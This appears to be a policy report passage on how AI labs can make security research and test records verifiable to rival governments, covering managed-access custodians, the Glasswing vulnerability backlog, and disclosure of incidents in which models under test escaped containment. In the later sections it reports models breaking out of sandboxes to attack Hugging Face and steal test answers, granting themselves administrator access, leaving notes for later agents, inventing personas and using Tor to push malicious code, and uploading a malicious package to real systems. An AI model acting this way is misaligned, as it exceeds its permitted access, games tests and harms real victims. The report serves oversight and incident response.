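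OpenAI did something similar to the second step after the Hugging Face break-in, but without an outside key holder. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. Erasing the model immediately would have looked like destroying evidence, because METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, were about to investigate how it had behaved.

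Labs may not always be able to choose whether to keep their records, because the safe harbor that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for export law could require labs to keep them for the government. Such a rule should at least let labs remove the most hazardous passages before officials review the records.

### Tiered access to hazardous data

Some hazardous records are worth sharing with a few people, and biology offers a recent example of how to do it. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. They sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When they brought a paper on this to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

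The team kept the finding confidential while it worked with DNA suppliers and biosecurity groups on better screening software. It published only after suppliers had widely adopted the improvements. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Science in October 2025.

The journal let the authors withhold some of their data and code, and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how other scientists can get them. The authors sorted the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, takes requests, and applicants must state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement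 that includes a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can release material when the danger passes, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program permanently.

An AI lab could hand its question sets and archived transcripts to a similar custodian. This would remove one reason for suspicion, because the lab would no longer decide who may see them. IBBIS is based in Switzerland and endorsed the same recommendations on safe proxies as the Chinese institutions, so the Chinese government might find it easier to accept than an American agency. The endowment also helps, because a custodian with permanent funding doesn't have to please a lab to stay funded.

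Microsoft's scheme would need changes before it could reassure a rival state. It is designed for scientists who want to repeat or extend the research, but a foreign official would want to know why a lab created the material. The custodian would need a separate access process for auditors, with its own rules about what they may report. Even then, American export law might stop the custodian from admitting a Chinese auditor.

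NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the tiered approach to software that designs biological molecules. It sets out risk levels for the tools, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify who they are. NTI adds that managed access provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. A custodian's log could support the same oversight of test products, since it would show whether a military laboratory had ever requested a question set and what the committee decided.

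### Why reporting a flaw is evidence of defense

A secret software flaw is valuable to a spy agency or a criminal only until someone repairs it. A lab that reports a flaw to the people who maintain the software therefore gives up a possible weapon. This is a loss only for an offensive lab, which would have been looking for such weapons.

Reporting software flaws can reassure rivals as well as customers. Anthropic's list of repaired flaws includes some in Linux, nginx and OpenSSL, which are free software used worldwide. A repair to Linux protects a power company in Sichuan as well as one in Ohio, provided each installs it. The repair may also close a route that American spies were using, so a lab acting as an arm of the NSA would have a reason not to report the flaw.

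The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a software flaw it has found or keep it secret. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, a board of agencies weighs how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence or law enforcement. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. Once a year, the board is supposed to reconsider the flaws it has kept secret. The NSA exploited one Windows flaw for years before its attack tool leaked in 2017. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw, and its many victims included British hospitals, where it disrupted services.

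The government's process covers flaws that the government holds. A company can report a flaw directly to the maintainers, leaving the board with nothing to decide. If a lab reported a flaw to the NSA first, the agencies could choose to keep it secret. Labs should therefore declare whether any government body learns of flaws before the maintainers do. This declaration would not cover flaws that the NSA itself finds with a lab's model.

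### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing shows how hard it is to report flaws at the rate AI finds them. When Anthropic launched it in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and the company held working exploits for some of them. Chinese officials saw the model as a weapon, as did Goldstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security* that it had created the "most potentially destructive cyberweapon in history."

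By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that people could not check and repair them as fast as the model found them, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic (2026) also runs a public dashboard for the open-source part of the work. On November 2, it showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
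|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had heard of 13% of the possible flaws and repaired fewer than 2%. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the flaws that the outside firms confirmed through the review process, so as many as 4,100 real flaws may have been waiting to be reported. Anthropic attributes this to limited capacity, which is believable given what maintainers have said, but a company that wanted to hoard flaws would give the same explanation. Whatever the reason, Anthropic has a large collection of unreported flaws, which could be put to other uses if someone stole them or a government ordered it.

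Anthropic's main answer is a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on the same date. Each entry starts as a hash of a secret description, so when Anthropic later publishes the description, readers can check that the text hasn't changed. This is better than a bare promise, and it partly addresses the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint after the May update that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

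The ledger has two weaknesses as evidence that Anthropic isn't hoarding flaws. It covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so a flaw the company meant to keep secret would never appear. The dates also come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online.

Independent checks have found problems. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, examined the ledger about five months after the launch. The dashboard listed 421 repairs, but the ledger listed only 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Untidy records make a missing entry harder to notice,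 though they are not a sign of weapons work. Garrity could find these problems only because Anthropic had published the data.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that from January 2027 the company will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90, or sooner if a patch comes out. The policy allows exceptions, including for "a compelling security-related reason", a phrase that a foreign reader will notice. A larger gap is that it sets no fixed deadline for first reporting a flaw to the maintainer, which is the stage where the backlog is, and promises only to do so as soon as possible.

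A stronger system would record every possible flaw as soon as the model finds it. The testing software could automatically send a hash of each record to an outside body, which would timestamp it. An auditor could then pick entries at random and ask what had happened to each. If a lab were secretly keeping 1% of its findings, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a sample of 300 would do so about 95% of the time. The lab could still cheat by running a search outside the system, but it would need separate software and staff willing to keep quiet.

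Working exploits need stricter rules than descriptions of flaws. Testers often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and maintainers may need it to check their repair. After that, the lab has little defensive reason to keep the exploit and could delete it, keeping only its hash.

### When models under test entered real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had attacked real organizations or people during hacking tests. Other companies reported incidents too.

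| Tester | What the models did | Who noticed first | When those affected heard from the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test | Hugging Face, on its own systems | July 21, about ten days after the main break-in began |
| **Anthropic** | Entered real organizations' systems in four incidents, from January onward | Anthropic, when it searched old transcripts in July and August | From July 27, months after the earliest incidents |
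| **AISI** | Took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, July 25–28 | AISI's security team, from unusual traffic on July 28 | In GitHub's case, before AISI published its report on August 4 |

OpenAI had the longest warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May 12, when a model in training left a note for other models on a server that supplied software packages. By May 26, models had used that server to reach the internet. One team saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what had happened. On July 4, the models' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests, and by July 8 the models were online again.

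Some agents have exploited material that earlier agents left behind. In a separate test run, another OpenAI model found leftover key material and used it to give itself administrator access, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Cleaning up after a test should therefore include removing accounts, passwords and notes that the models created for themselves.

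The AISI incident would probably have looked worst to a foreign government that discovered it on its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, sent some of its traffic through the Tor anonymity network, and edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. The incident would have looked to an outsider like a covert operation run from a British government computer, using methods that intelligence services also use.

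With better containment, there would have been no incidents for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic wrongly believed that its partner's test environment was closed to the internet, and AISI had opened its own on purpose, so closing the connection would probably have prevented both sets of incidents. But OpenAI's environment was closed except for the package server, and the models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. When testing models this capable, a lab also needs a person or an automated system to monitor the test as it runs.

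Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should isolate the test from the internet by default, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and run a live monitor that stops the model if it goes outside those limits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises similar protections and a centralized process for handling incidents. Such a process might have helped the warning in May reach the right people.

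Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until July 20. For those four days, the public knew about the attack but not its source, and a Chinese victim could have blamed the NSA. Prompt notice would have changed who got the blame, but OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection, so most of the delay was in detection. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore be no faster than the lab's own monitoring.

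AISI did much better at this stage. Its staff began investigating within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour. If an accusation had come a day later, the institute would already have had the logs and an explanation.

The records can also help an outsider judge whether the explanation is true. Anthropic published the transcript of its most worrying case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 real systems installed it. Readers can see that the testers had set a fictional exercise and that the model found its own way to real victims. Anthropic also corrected its explanation, though doing so did some harm to its reputation. In July, it said the models attacked because they believed everything was simulated. In September, it said it had been too confident about that, and that Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly despite clear evidence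 that it was on the real internet.

A good notice would give the victim the time of the attack, the addresses and accounts the model used, the instructions it had received, and a list of what it took. In Anthropic's worst case by impact, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and OpenAI's models copied private files from Hugging Face. Stolen data is also a product of the test, and it would be harder to explain to a foreign government that later found out about it than anything else the lab might hold. The lab should delete its copy as soon as the victim and any investigators have finished with it, and confirm the deletion in writing.
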